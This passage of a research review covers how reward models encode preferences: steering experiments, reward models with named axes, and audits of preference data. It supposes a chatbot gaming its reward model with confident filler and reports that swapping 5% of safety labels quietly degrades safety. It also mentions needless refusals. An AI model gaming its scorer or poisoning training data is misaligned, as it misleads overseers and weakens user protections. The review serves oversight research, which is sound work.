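Nadaf also scored pairs of answers that differed in a single quality. On average, Skywork gave lower scores to the longer versions and to the more confident versions, although the cosines for verbosity and confidence are positive. It also penalised flattering agreement with a false claim. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement but not flattery, which could explain why the cosine for agreement is high despite this result. Two or three pairs per quality are too few to establish which method is right, but the results show that a positive cosine alone isn't enough to conclude that a model rewards the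 named quality.

### Who wrote the texts

The direction also depends on the texts used to define the concept. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting texts for six concepts from identical prompts. They computed a direction from each model's texts and measured the cosine between the two. To check for noise, they split each model's texts in half and compared the directions from the two halves.

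| Concept | Cosine between the two writers | Cosine between halves, for each writer |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 and 0.945 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972 and 0.952 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971 and 0.942 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 and 0.986 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990 and 0.981 |
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 and 0.981 |
| Average | 0.667 | about 0.95 |

Splitting the texts in half would suggest that all six directions are reliable, because both halves share the writer's habits. Using a second writer shows that the repetition direction is unreliable. The two writers' repetition directions point in partly opposite ways, so a reward model that seems to reward repetition according to one could seem to penalise it according to the other. Repetition lowers the average a lot, and without it the average would be 0.85. Eldagla and colleagues read the texts and found that both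 writing models had followed the instructions correctly.

Two studies of the same reward model show a similar discrepancy. Nadaf's helpfulness direction has a cosine of 0.290 with Skywork's reward head, while the one from Eldagla and colleagues has a cosine of 0.494. For confidence, the two cosines are close, at 0.261 and 0.252.

Concepts with different names can also have nearly the same direction. In a set of 11 concepts from Eldagla and colleagues, the directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so measurements along them could not distinguish a model that rewards safe answers from one that rewards answers expressing good values. By one measure of variety, the 11 directions were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

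These problems matter most when the alignments are small. The population direction had cosines of at most 0.08 with the 11 concepts. Seven of these cosines were larger than chance would explain, but the closest concept, confidence, accounts for only 0.6% of the direction's squared length. With texts from the second writer, the cosine for diversity was no longer distinguishable from chance. Eldagla and colleagues recommend naming the model that wrote the texts or averaging over several writers.

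### Contributions and interventions

Nadaf compared each part's attribution (its contribution to the score) with the effect of swapping that part's activity. He used only three pairs of answers per model for this comparison, rather than the roughly 695 in the rest of his study. The table shows the rank correlation for each pair. The average was −0.256 on Skywork and −0.027 on ArmoRM.

| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
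|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

Each correlation covers 64 parts of the network, two from each of its 32 layers. The two helpfulness correlations and Skywork's correctness correlation were statistically significant. However, the parts affect one another, so they provide less evidence than 64 independent observations would.

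In Skywork's helpfulness pair, a part of the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but swapping its activity had almost no effect. Swapping a part of the first layer changed the reward by 30.3 points, nearly five times the typical gap between two such answers. If the swap had only given one answer the qualities of the other, the reward should have changed by about the size of that gap. The swap may instead have disrupted the model's processing of the text, because it copies activity position by position between answers with different words in those positions. Nadaf acknowledges that swaps can put a network into states that ordinary text never produces.

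### Steering a model's choices

Researchers have also added directions to language models that write answers and make choices. The clearest effect comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), which studied models' own preferences between tasks, not people's preferences between answers. The team repeatedly offered a model two tasks, recorded which one it carried out, and used these choices to fit a score to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's internal state.

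On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.867 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B. To test causation, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the model's internal state at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. In Gemma, varying the strength from −6% to +6% of the internal state's typical size raised the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

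The probe predicted better in Qwen, but the same methods produced no comparable change there. This suggests that a direction that predicts a preference more accurately can still have less effect on it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture, which activates different parts of the network for different inputs, may respond differently to steering at a single layer.

The name "preference" also needs qualification, because the direction separated true statements from false ones and so could partly reflect something like approval or correctness. Several other directions, at right angles to it, also predicted the choices. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the direction ranked harmful tasks above harmless ones, reversing its earlier order. A probe that used only the text of the conversation didn't reverse its ranking, which supports the interpretation that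 the direction tracks what the current character prefers. Because of the reversal, a high value along the direction can indicate opposite things in different conversations.

The character a model plays may correspond to a direction. According to Gilg and colleagues, Chen and colleagues extracted "persona vectors" for traits such as evil and sycophancy and used them to predict and steer behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links language models' default helpful character to a single direction and reports that some prompts and some ordinary conversations move models away from it.

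*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) studies patience using a direction computed as the difference between the model's average activations for short-term and long-term answers. Adding or subtracting this direction changed the model's choices on new questions with a similar structure. Other kinds of probe classified the answers slightly better, but the study used this direction for steering.

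In *BACH-V* (2026), probes recognised the intended human values in all three tests. Steering worked in the two tests that involved concrete material but had no significant effect when both the probe's training texts and the test texts were abstract. The paper suggests that abstract values may act as stable reference points that resist steering.

The effect of steering also depends on its strength. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this effect in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two choices. At low strengths, the log-odds change almost in proportion to the strength, by an amount that depends on how closely the added direction matches the model's preference direction. At high strengths, the effect collapses. A steering test can therefore give a weak result because the strength was wrong, even if the direction was right.

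### Steering compared with prompting

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods for making two versions of Gemma 2 express particular concepts, such as a topic or style, while answering ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how clearly it expressed the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. The table shows the changes for the smaller model on English requests.

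| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Standard prompt naming the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Adding the difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR, a learned direction with variable strength | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The standard concept direction produced about a third of the gain of the prompt written for each concept and made the text much less fluent. In four other languages, the gain stayed the same but the loss of fluency rose to 0.58. The direction of a trained linear probe did even worse, improving a combined score for all three qualities by less than 0.1.

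A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did. Yang and colleagues also measured effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage on average.

Prompting isn't really a substitute for steering in interpretation, because it doesn't test whether a particular direction has the meaning someone gave it. But comparing the two suggests that concept directions are rather crude versions of the concepts. If a direction contained only politeness, adding a moderate amount of it shouldn't make the text less fluent.

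### What else changes

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured these unintended changes more fully. The researchers defined 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and refusal, and computed a direction for each in three language models. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. The researchers added each of these directions at several strengths, and a separate model scored the answers for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

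Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. It ranged from terse answers to elaborate ones with more explanation and initiative. Many of the directions therefore partly control how much the model elaborates, regardless of the behaviour they are named after. Length alone accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

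The side effects of steering were often asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict these asymmetries. Ordinary cosines explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%.

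Angles between concept directions inside a language model support only limited inferences. At the last layer of a reward model, the angle between an added direction and the reward head determines the change in score exactly. When a direction is added at an earlier layer, the rest of the network processes it before it affects the output. Ong and colleagues modelled this processing from unsteered text, and in 68% to 78% of cases they correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease.

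A steering method can also succeed on its target value and still distort the relationships between values. *Steering Geometry* (2026) tests steering against Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which describes how values such as security, tradition and independence relate to one another. Among methods with similar accuracy on the target value, some moved related values as the theory predicts, while others moved them unpredictably.

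### Causal claims about people

Even a perfectly clean steering experiment can't show whether making an answer funnier would lead people to choose it more often. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out what is needed to support a claim like this about people.

They define the effect of a quality by comparing two answers that differ only in that quality. Let k be the quality and z all the other features that matter. The effect is

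the average over z of P(an answer with k and z beats an answer without k but with the same z)

A result of 50% means that the quality makes no difference. Suppose people choose the version with a joke 70% of the time when both answers are short, and 40% of the time when both are long. If half of the answers are short, the average is 55%, so jokes help. If only a fifth are short, it is 46%, so jokes hurt. The effect can therefore change sign depending on which answers someone averages over, even if people's tastes stay the same.

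Ordinary preference data can reveal this effect if three conditions hold. The recorded choice has to be the one the person would make whenever they saw that pair. The features in z have to include everything about the texts that affects people's choices. Every combination of features has to occur in the data, so, for example, jokes can't appear only in short answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that these conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

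The remaining condition is that the pairs people see are unrelated to what they would prefer. This fails easily when people write their own prompts. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask specialised questions, receive technical answers and like technical answers more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that technical language makes answers better for everyone.

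Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this problem on HH-RLHF, which contains some prompts that ask for help and others that try to elicit harmful answers. They used a version in which each pair of answers had two artificial labels, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and varied how often a judge's goal matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, three kinds of reward model predicted new matching choices well. All three scored below 55% on pairs where the goal and the prompt didn't match, even though they were given the judge's goal.

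Including more mismatched examples in training improved these scores, as did giving the model a separate reward head for each goal. Discouraging the model from storing information about the prompt type improved them further. But the researchers knew each judge's goal, and developers usually don't.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random assignment of prompts and answers as the best solution. It would break the link between what people ask and what they like. But people would have to judge answers to questions they hadn't asked, and someone without medical training may be unable to tell whether a technical answer is good.

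## Models whose axes are named in advance

A concept direction adds a name to a finished model, which may not use the named quality. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the qualities first and building a model that calculates its score from them. Each quality is then a named axis, and anyone can see how much it contributed to a score.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that gets 40% of its score from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer would see that length counts for too much and could remove it from the score. An ordinary reward model might favour the same answer for the same reasons, but nobody could tell by looking at its reward head.

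### Nineteen rated qualities

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM, which scores each answer on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and the readability of code. They started from an existing reward model based on Llama 3 8B and kept it fixed. Eight datasets supplied answers that people or language models had rated on these objectives. For each objective, they used linear regression to find the vector whose dot product with an answer's embedding best predicted the rating. The 19 axes are therefore much like probes of an ordinary reward model, except that ArmoRM's final score depends on them.

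A small gating network reads the prompt and gives each objective a weight. The weights can't be negative, and they sum to 1. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. Its weighted total is 0.83 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which might suit a mathematics question, but 0.41 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which might suit a question about explosives.

Most of the objectives turned out to favour verbose answers, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

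r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity

Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score was uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The correction may work less well on other data. It also changes what the axes mean, since "helpfulness" now measures how much more helpful an answer is than expected for its verbosity.

### Questions in plain language

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, don't need rated answers. Their method asks a language model 13 questions about each answer, such as whether it is factually correct or easy to read, and gets a score from 1 to 10 for each. The answer's length is a fourteenth feature. After rescaling the features to have the same average and spread, they fit a logistic regression to people's choices:

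P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(λ·(f₁ − f₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with 14 named numbers, f, replacing the embedding and the weights λ replacing the reward head.

In one example, someone asks what they can create with Java. One answer describes Java as a language for creating applications, and the other is just "Robots". The table uses GPT-3.5's scores for five of the qualities and the weights fitted to HH-RLHF.

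| Quality | First answer | "Robots" | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.187 | 0.42 |
| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| Helpful | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| Considers the context | 2.117 | −0.239 | 0.043 | 0.10 |
| Readable | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.184 | 0 |

These contributions add up to 0.93. If the answers were equal in every other respect, the model would give the first a 72% chance of winning.

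The explanation is easy to follow but partly wrong. Factual correctness contributes most to the gap, even though "Robots" is a correct answer, if an unhelpfully short one. Another answer in the paper attributes the *Mona Lisa* to an invented 18th-century painter and still scores 0.278 for correctness, well above "Robots". GPT-3.5 seems to have given answers higher correctness scores for being fuller.

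The best evidence for the method comes from a test in which models' scores were used to select answers. Go and colleagues treated the scores of a separate reward model as people's true preferences and trained new models on its choices. They then had each new model pick the best of a growing number of answers, and measured the rank correlation between its own average score for the picks and the "true" one. With Flan-T5, a small language model, answering the questions, the correlation was 0.93 on both HH-RLHF and SHP, a dataset of replies on Reddit. For an ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5, it was 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on SHP, so its scores on SHP were almost no guide to whether the answers were really improving. Training a chatbot with a reward model similarly favors answers that the reward model scores highly.

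One of the researchers suggests in a blog post, also called *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, that a model with only 13 parameters is very hard to exploit. Having so few weights limits how closely the regression can fit quirks in people's choices. But Flan-T5 has three billion parameters, and a chatbot could learn to exploit its mistakes, perhaps by adding confident detail to raise the score for correctness. The researcher also points out that the language model scores each quality separately, without information about how the score will be used, which makes strategic scoring harder.

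### Choosing which labels to buy

Zhang and colleagues object that reward models with named dimensions need expensive rated data, and that the names reveal little about what goes on inside each dimension. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the cost in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model where all the information must pass through named concepts. Their model uses ten concepts, including honesty, safety and readability, and weights them according to the prompt, as ArmoRM does.

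A label in this system says which of two answers is better on one concept, so labelling a pair fully would take ten judgments. The method instead buys the labels with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50% chance and 0 for certainty. The averages are over different versions of the model that are plausible given the data so far. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since the gain would then never be positive.)

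Suppose one version gives a 90% chance that answer A is more honest and another gives 10%. The average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's entropy is 0.47 bits. The gain is the difference, 0.53 bits, because a label would help show which version is right. If both versions gave 50%, perhaps because the answers are equally honest, the model would learn nothing from a label and the gain would be zero.

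Over five runs, this rule improved the model's accuracy on the concepts faster than choosing labels at random did, but accuracy on preferences was about the same with both methods. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues calculated the preferences as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts. The experiment shows how to learn named axes from fewer labels. It can't show whether ten concepts are enough to explain real people's choices, because the calculated preferences depended only on those ten.

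### Dimensions drawn from written reasons

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to write the list of qualities, which otherwise has to be written by hand. For each of 100 pairs of options, such as two films, the model writes five reasons people might choose each side. It then merges the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses these into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends.

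| Subject | Dimension | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Privacy | "Public" | "Private" |
| Films | Emotional depth | "Emotionally Neutral", such as *Meet the Spartans* | "Highly Emotional", such as *The Color Purple* |
| Wines | Floral aroma | "Non-floral", such as Barolo | "Floral", such as Riesling |

To connect a dimension to the embedding, the language model compares many pairs of options on that dimension alone. A Bradley-Terry model turns these judgments into a score for each option, and a regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best predicts the scores. The result is a set of concept directions chosen because they might matter to people's choices.

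The ten dimensions for films capture 14.6% of the variation between the films' embeddings. This is 47% of the maximum for any ten directions, which the first ten principal components reach. For chatbot answers, 15 dimensions capture only 6.2%, or 14% of the maximum, and they overlap much more than the film dimensions do. The researchers derived these 15 dimensions from only 50 answers.

### How people edit the model's conclusions

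Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the dimensions on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. In some groups, the screen also showed three conclusions drawn from each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". One group could keep or remove each conclusion, and another could change it to any of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

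The model then finds the person's ten weights, θ, by minimising

(error in predicting choices) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ contains the weights implied by the edits and μ determines how much the edits count. The table shows the changes in accuracy on choices left out of the fit, in percentage points.

| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
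| Adding edits that keep or remove conclusions | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding edits on five levels | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The first row is a weak test of the names, because ten random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically capture about 0.2% of the variation between options. Almost any sensible choice should beat them. Principal components are a better comparison. The named dimensions predicted choices better than principal components did for dilemmas and about equally well for films, so using only named qualities didn't make the model less accurate than an unnamed model of the same size.

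Edits helped most when the model had seen few choices. The gains in the table depend on settings that the researchers selected by cross-validation after the experiment. With the original settings, the gains from edits ranged from 0.1 to 1.8 points, and only the largest was statistically significant.

Participants still preferred the profiles that took their edits into account, and this preference was stronger for films, where keeping or removing conclusions hadn't improved accuracy. Perhaps people like a profile that repeats what they have just said. Someone's approval of a description of their tastes is poor evidence that the description predicts their choices.

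### Accuracy compared with unnamed models

The other designs also compare well with models without named axes. RewardBench is an earlier version of the test used to compare SARM and Skywork. The win rates measure how often Claude 2, a language model, preferred the answer each model picked as the best of 16 to a randomly chosen one.

| Test | Named model | Score | Unnamed model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
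| RewardBench | ArmoRM | 89.0 | The reward model it was built on | 83.6 |
| Win rate, HH-RLHF | Questions to Flan-T5 | 74.2% | Reward model based on Flan-T5 | 58.8% |
| Win rate, SHP | Questions to Flan-T5 | 58.0% | Reward model based on Flan-T5 | 56.4% |
| Win rate, HH-RLHF | Questions to GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | Reward model trained on more data | 82.9% |

It is less clear that naming the axes caused ArmoRM's advantage, since the model learned from more than 500,000 detailed ratings as well as from comparisons. Most of the advantage came from reasoning and difficult chat questions. On ordinary chat, ArmoRM scored slightly lower than the model it was built on (96.9 against 99.4).

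Go and colleagues also tried asking Flan-T5 only whether an answer was helpful. This single question gave a win rate of 70.7% on HH-RLHF, so about three quarters of the improvement over the ordinary reward model came simply from consulting a language model. The other features added 3.5 points, about one standard error. Go and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model had too little training data, and the last row of the table supports this.

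### An audit of ArmoRM's labels

A model can predict choices well even if its axes don't measure what they are named for. For each of ArmoRM's 19 axes, an independent audit first trained probes to tell from an answer's embedding whether the answer scored above or below the median. The audit treated the probes' accuracy, which ranged from 73.8% to 92.3%, as evidence that the model had learned something real for each label.

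But each axis score is itself a dot product with that embedding, so a probe that used the same vector would always be right, even for an axis made of random numbers. The probes were less than perfectly accurate only because the audit first compressed the embedding to 50 principal components. Their accuracy is therefore not evidence of whether the "honesty" axis measures honesty.

The audit then checked how often each axis gave the higher score to the answer people had chosen. Only one of the 19 axes reached 65% on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, compared with 17 on RewardBench. The table gives results for five axes, including a test on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers on the same five qualities. In the last column, the two answers in each pair differ by at least two points on the named quality and by at most one on the others.

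| Axis | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, pairs differing mainly in this quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |

The last column is the best test of the labels. An accurate verbosity axis should predict choices badly wherever people prefer short answers. This may explain the HH-RLHF results, because the audit used the first 800 pairs in the file rather than a random sample. If most of them came from the harmlessness part, where the better answer is often a brief refusal, even a perfect helpfulness axis could score below 50%.

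On the targeted pairs, ArmoRM measures verbosity very well and probably complexity too, though complexity had only 35 pairs. It is much weaker on correctness and helpfulness, which matter more and are harder to judge from the text. Even these results may overstate ArmoRM's accuracy, since it was trained on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with the same five ratings.

The audit also seems to have mislabelled some axes. Its names include "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which are among the 19 objectives that Wang and colleagues list. The five names in the table are on that list, and the 95% for verbosity would be hard to explain if that label were on the wrong axis. The audit's figures for qualities such as safety are less trustworthy.

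### Overlapping labels

Wang and colleagues knew that some of their objectives were nearly the same, but kept them separate because the raters and instructions differed. Helpfulness appears twice, rated once by 200 people in the United States and once by GPT-4, and "correctness" is very close to "truthfulness". Several other objectives are general verdicts such as "overall quality", and tracing a high score to one of these doesn't explain the score.

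In the audit, the scores for helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94. Across all 19 axes, 25 of the 171 pairs had correlations above 0.7, although their vectors were nearly at right angles. With so much overlap, attributing an answer's high score to helpfulness rather than correctness means little.

The weights are also unreliable, because the features overlap so much that people's choices barely determine how much weight each one should get. In the compositional models, readability had a weight of 0.184 when GPT-3.5 answered the questions and −0.120 when Flan-T5 did, although both regressions used choices from the same dataset. A reader would conclude from the first weight that people like readable answers, and from the second the opposite. The weight on helpfulness fell from 0.246 to 0.037.

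### Unnamed information in named axes

A named axis can also carry information not covered by its name, a problem known as leakage. Suppose people like jokes, but a model's only concepts are helpfulness and honesty. If the model learns from concept labels and choices at the same time, it can improve its predictions by adding 0.05 to the helpfulness score of every answer with a joke. If most pairs differ in helpfulness by more than 0.05, it will still get nearly all the helpfulness labels right. Checking the axis against its labels would therefore miss the problem, and an analyst would attribute the effect of jokes to helpfulness.

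Laguna and colleagues train their model on both objectives together, which leaves it open to leakage, a vulnerability of concept bottlenecks that they acknowledge. ArmoRM is better protected because its axes are already fixed when it learns from people's choices, and only the gating weights can change. But leakage can still enter through the ratings if raters find funny answers more helpful. In the compositional models it enters through the language model's judgments, as when GPT-3.5 marked "Robots" down for factual correctness.

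Laguna and colleagues also warn about leakage from earlier training. Embeddings from Llama 3 8B, which had probably been trained on UltraFeedback, already correlated strongly with the concepts, and collecting more labels hardly helped. They used the older Llama 2 for their main experiment.

Some designs deliberately combine named signals with unnamed information. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) adds four named signals to an ordinary text embedding: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. On HH-RLHF, the AUC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But the weights on the named signals don't fully explain the score, because the embedding can also affect it through unnamed features. Even the weight on length is ambiguous if length can also be inferred from the embedding.

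### Concerns missing from the list

ArmoRM has five objectives for code and one for safety, but none for telling users what they want to hear. It also has none for humour, informality or willingness to give a definite opinion, each of which predicted people's choices in at least one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied.

Automating the list doesn't solve this. The 15 dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues obtained for chatbot answers include sustainability, historical context and community focus, but not safety, honesty or accuracy. As with sparse features, a quality can enter their list only if the sampled answers differ in it. The language model must also name it as a reason for choosing an answer. Their sample may have contained no dangerous answers, in which case nothing would have prompted the model to mention safety.

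If the named axes omit a concern that affects people's choices, the model either ignores it and predicts choices less well, or represents it on an axis named for something else, which is called leakage. Developers can look for the first problem by training a model with unnamed axes on the same choices and checking whether it predicts better. Leakage is harder to detect because the model with named axes may predict just as well as the one without.

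## What overseers could check with named axes

An incomplete list of axes can still help overseers, such as a developer's safety team, an outside auditor or a regulator. They usually want to know whether something specific has gone wrong in people's recorded choices, the reward model or the finished chatbot, and rarely need a full account of what people prefer.

### Does the data reward something unwanted?

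An overseer can inspect the comparisons before anyone trains a model on them. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate on LMArena more than any other quality did. To find out why, Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Typically, one answer rightly refused a toxic request, and the voter chose the other, which complied. Voters also disliked answers that avoided sexual descriptions. This preference remained when the researchers left out every pair with an explicit refusal, about 9% of the data, so it wasn't only a dislike of refusals.

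Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on such votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

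This check relies on the prediction test, because the feature's name has to describe pairs that nobody used to choose it. The retraining adds evidence that these votes caused much of the safety problem, but the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Someone who already suspected refusals might find many of the same pairs by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that". The features' main advantage is that nobody had to suspect refusals in advance.

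Swapping labels also replaces the voters' judgement with the researchers', which can have large effects elsewhere. LMArena ranks chatbots using Elo, a rating system from chess. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores with swapped labels, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to raise its expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 66%. An overseer who swaps labels should also test the new reward model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, in case it now favours needless refusals.

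### Does the reward model score the wrong things?

Checking the preference data isn't enough, because developers build reward models from language models that have already learned from other text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models from both and controlled for the source and quantity of preference data. A reward model can therefore have an unwanted preference that no comparison in its preference data supports.

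In 2024, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* searched for such preferences in a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers estimated how much each of about 32,000 features per layer affected the score, then removed the 300 most promising ones in turn and measured what changed. The model gave lower scores to text with web addresses, repetition or the phrase "I don't know". It gave higher scores to exchanges of thanks and admissions of error, so adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score.

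The study tested causation by rewriting the text and by removing features. The rewrites usually changed the score in the expected direction, but removing the matching features accounted for only part of the change. Features that responded to film titles and famous names didn't lead to any successful rewrites.

A reader of the study counted phrases in the training data. When only one of two answers contained "https://", that answer lost 940 times out of 1,139, or 83% of the time. With "I don't know", it lost 58% of the time. The model's penalty for web addresses therefore reflected the data fairly accurately, though it is a bad rule for judging answers. Another reader asked whether researchers could have found the same quirks by reading high-scoring answers and testing their guesses. The author replied that features help to separate effects when a rewrite changes several things at once. The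 study did not compare the two methods.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked specifically for safety features. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly concerned with safety, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each reward model's internal states. They then gave every feature a contrast score:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻)/(h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ is the feature's total strength in preferred answers, h⁻ is its total strength in rejected ones, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. C keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500 = 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores about 0.02.

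GPT-4o rated the features with the largest contrasts for their relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that got the top rating. On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time. But they were judging whether a feature is about safety, which is easier than judging exactly what it responds to. For example, GPT-4o described the top feature as capturing content that promotes harm or discrimination. Yet its contrast score was +0.59, which by the formula means it was more active in the *preferred* answers. Unless the sign is a misprint, the feature may respond to safe answers about harmful subjects. An overseer who relied on GPT-4o's description could conclude that the reward model rewards harmful content.

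Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to score each training pair for safety. They then removed the lowest-scoring pairs to clean the data, or swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs to damage it. For comparison, they also chose pairs at random or by the gap between the reward model's scores. The table shows the RewardBench results for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
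|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Remove 4%, chosen by features | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Remove 4%, chosen by reward gap | 92.8 | 88.8 | 94.5 | 91.9 |
| Remove 4%, chosen at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Swap 5%, chosen by features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Swap 5%, chosen by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Swap 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |

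The gains from cleaning are small. Removing random pairs raised the larger model's chat score by 3.6 points, more than any of the safety gains, so any single safety gain could easily be noise. But removing pairs chosen using the features led to better safety scores than removing random pairs, for both models and at all five removal rates tested, from 2% to 10%.

Swapping 5% of the labels lowered the safety scores by about 20 points without lowering the chat scores, which is much stronger evidence that the features identify pairs that matter for safety. This is also a security risk, because someone with access to the data could weaken a model's safety without ordinary chat tests detecting it. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether simply asking GPT-4o which pairs were unsafe would have worked as well, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder added.

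### Scoring every possible one-word answer

An overseer can also look for bad preferences without naming any axes. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word piece in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model based on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers, and each based on Gemma scored about 256,000.

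One small Gemma model gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope". It gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crimes, but also to "blacks" and "pathologist". Christian and colleagues then compared the models with a ranking from a website where 12,515 people had compared pairs drawn from more than 7,000 things, people and ideas. The models' rank correlation with the human ranking averaged 0.29, while the correlation between two models was typically 0.55. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

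The obvious label for this pattern, "hostility to minorities", may be wrong. In a related search for short answers, one model gave very low scores to "Jews" both as the greatest thing ever and as the worst. A model that had learned to disparage a group should score it highly as the worst. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have taught the models to avoid any mention of certain groups. Such a model could still do harm by steering a chatbot away from legitimate discussion of those groups, but fixing that would require a different remedy than fixing hostility.

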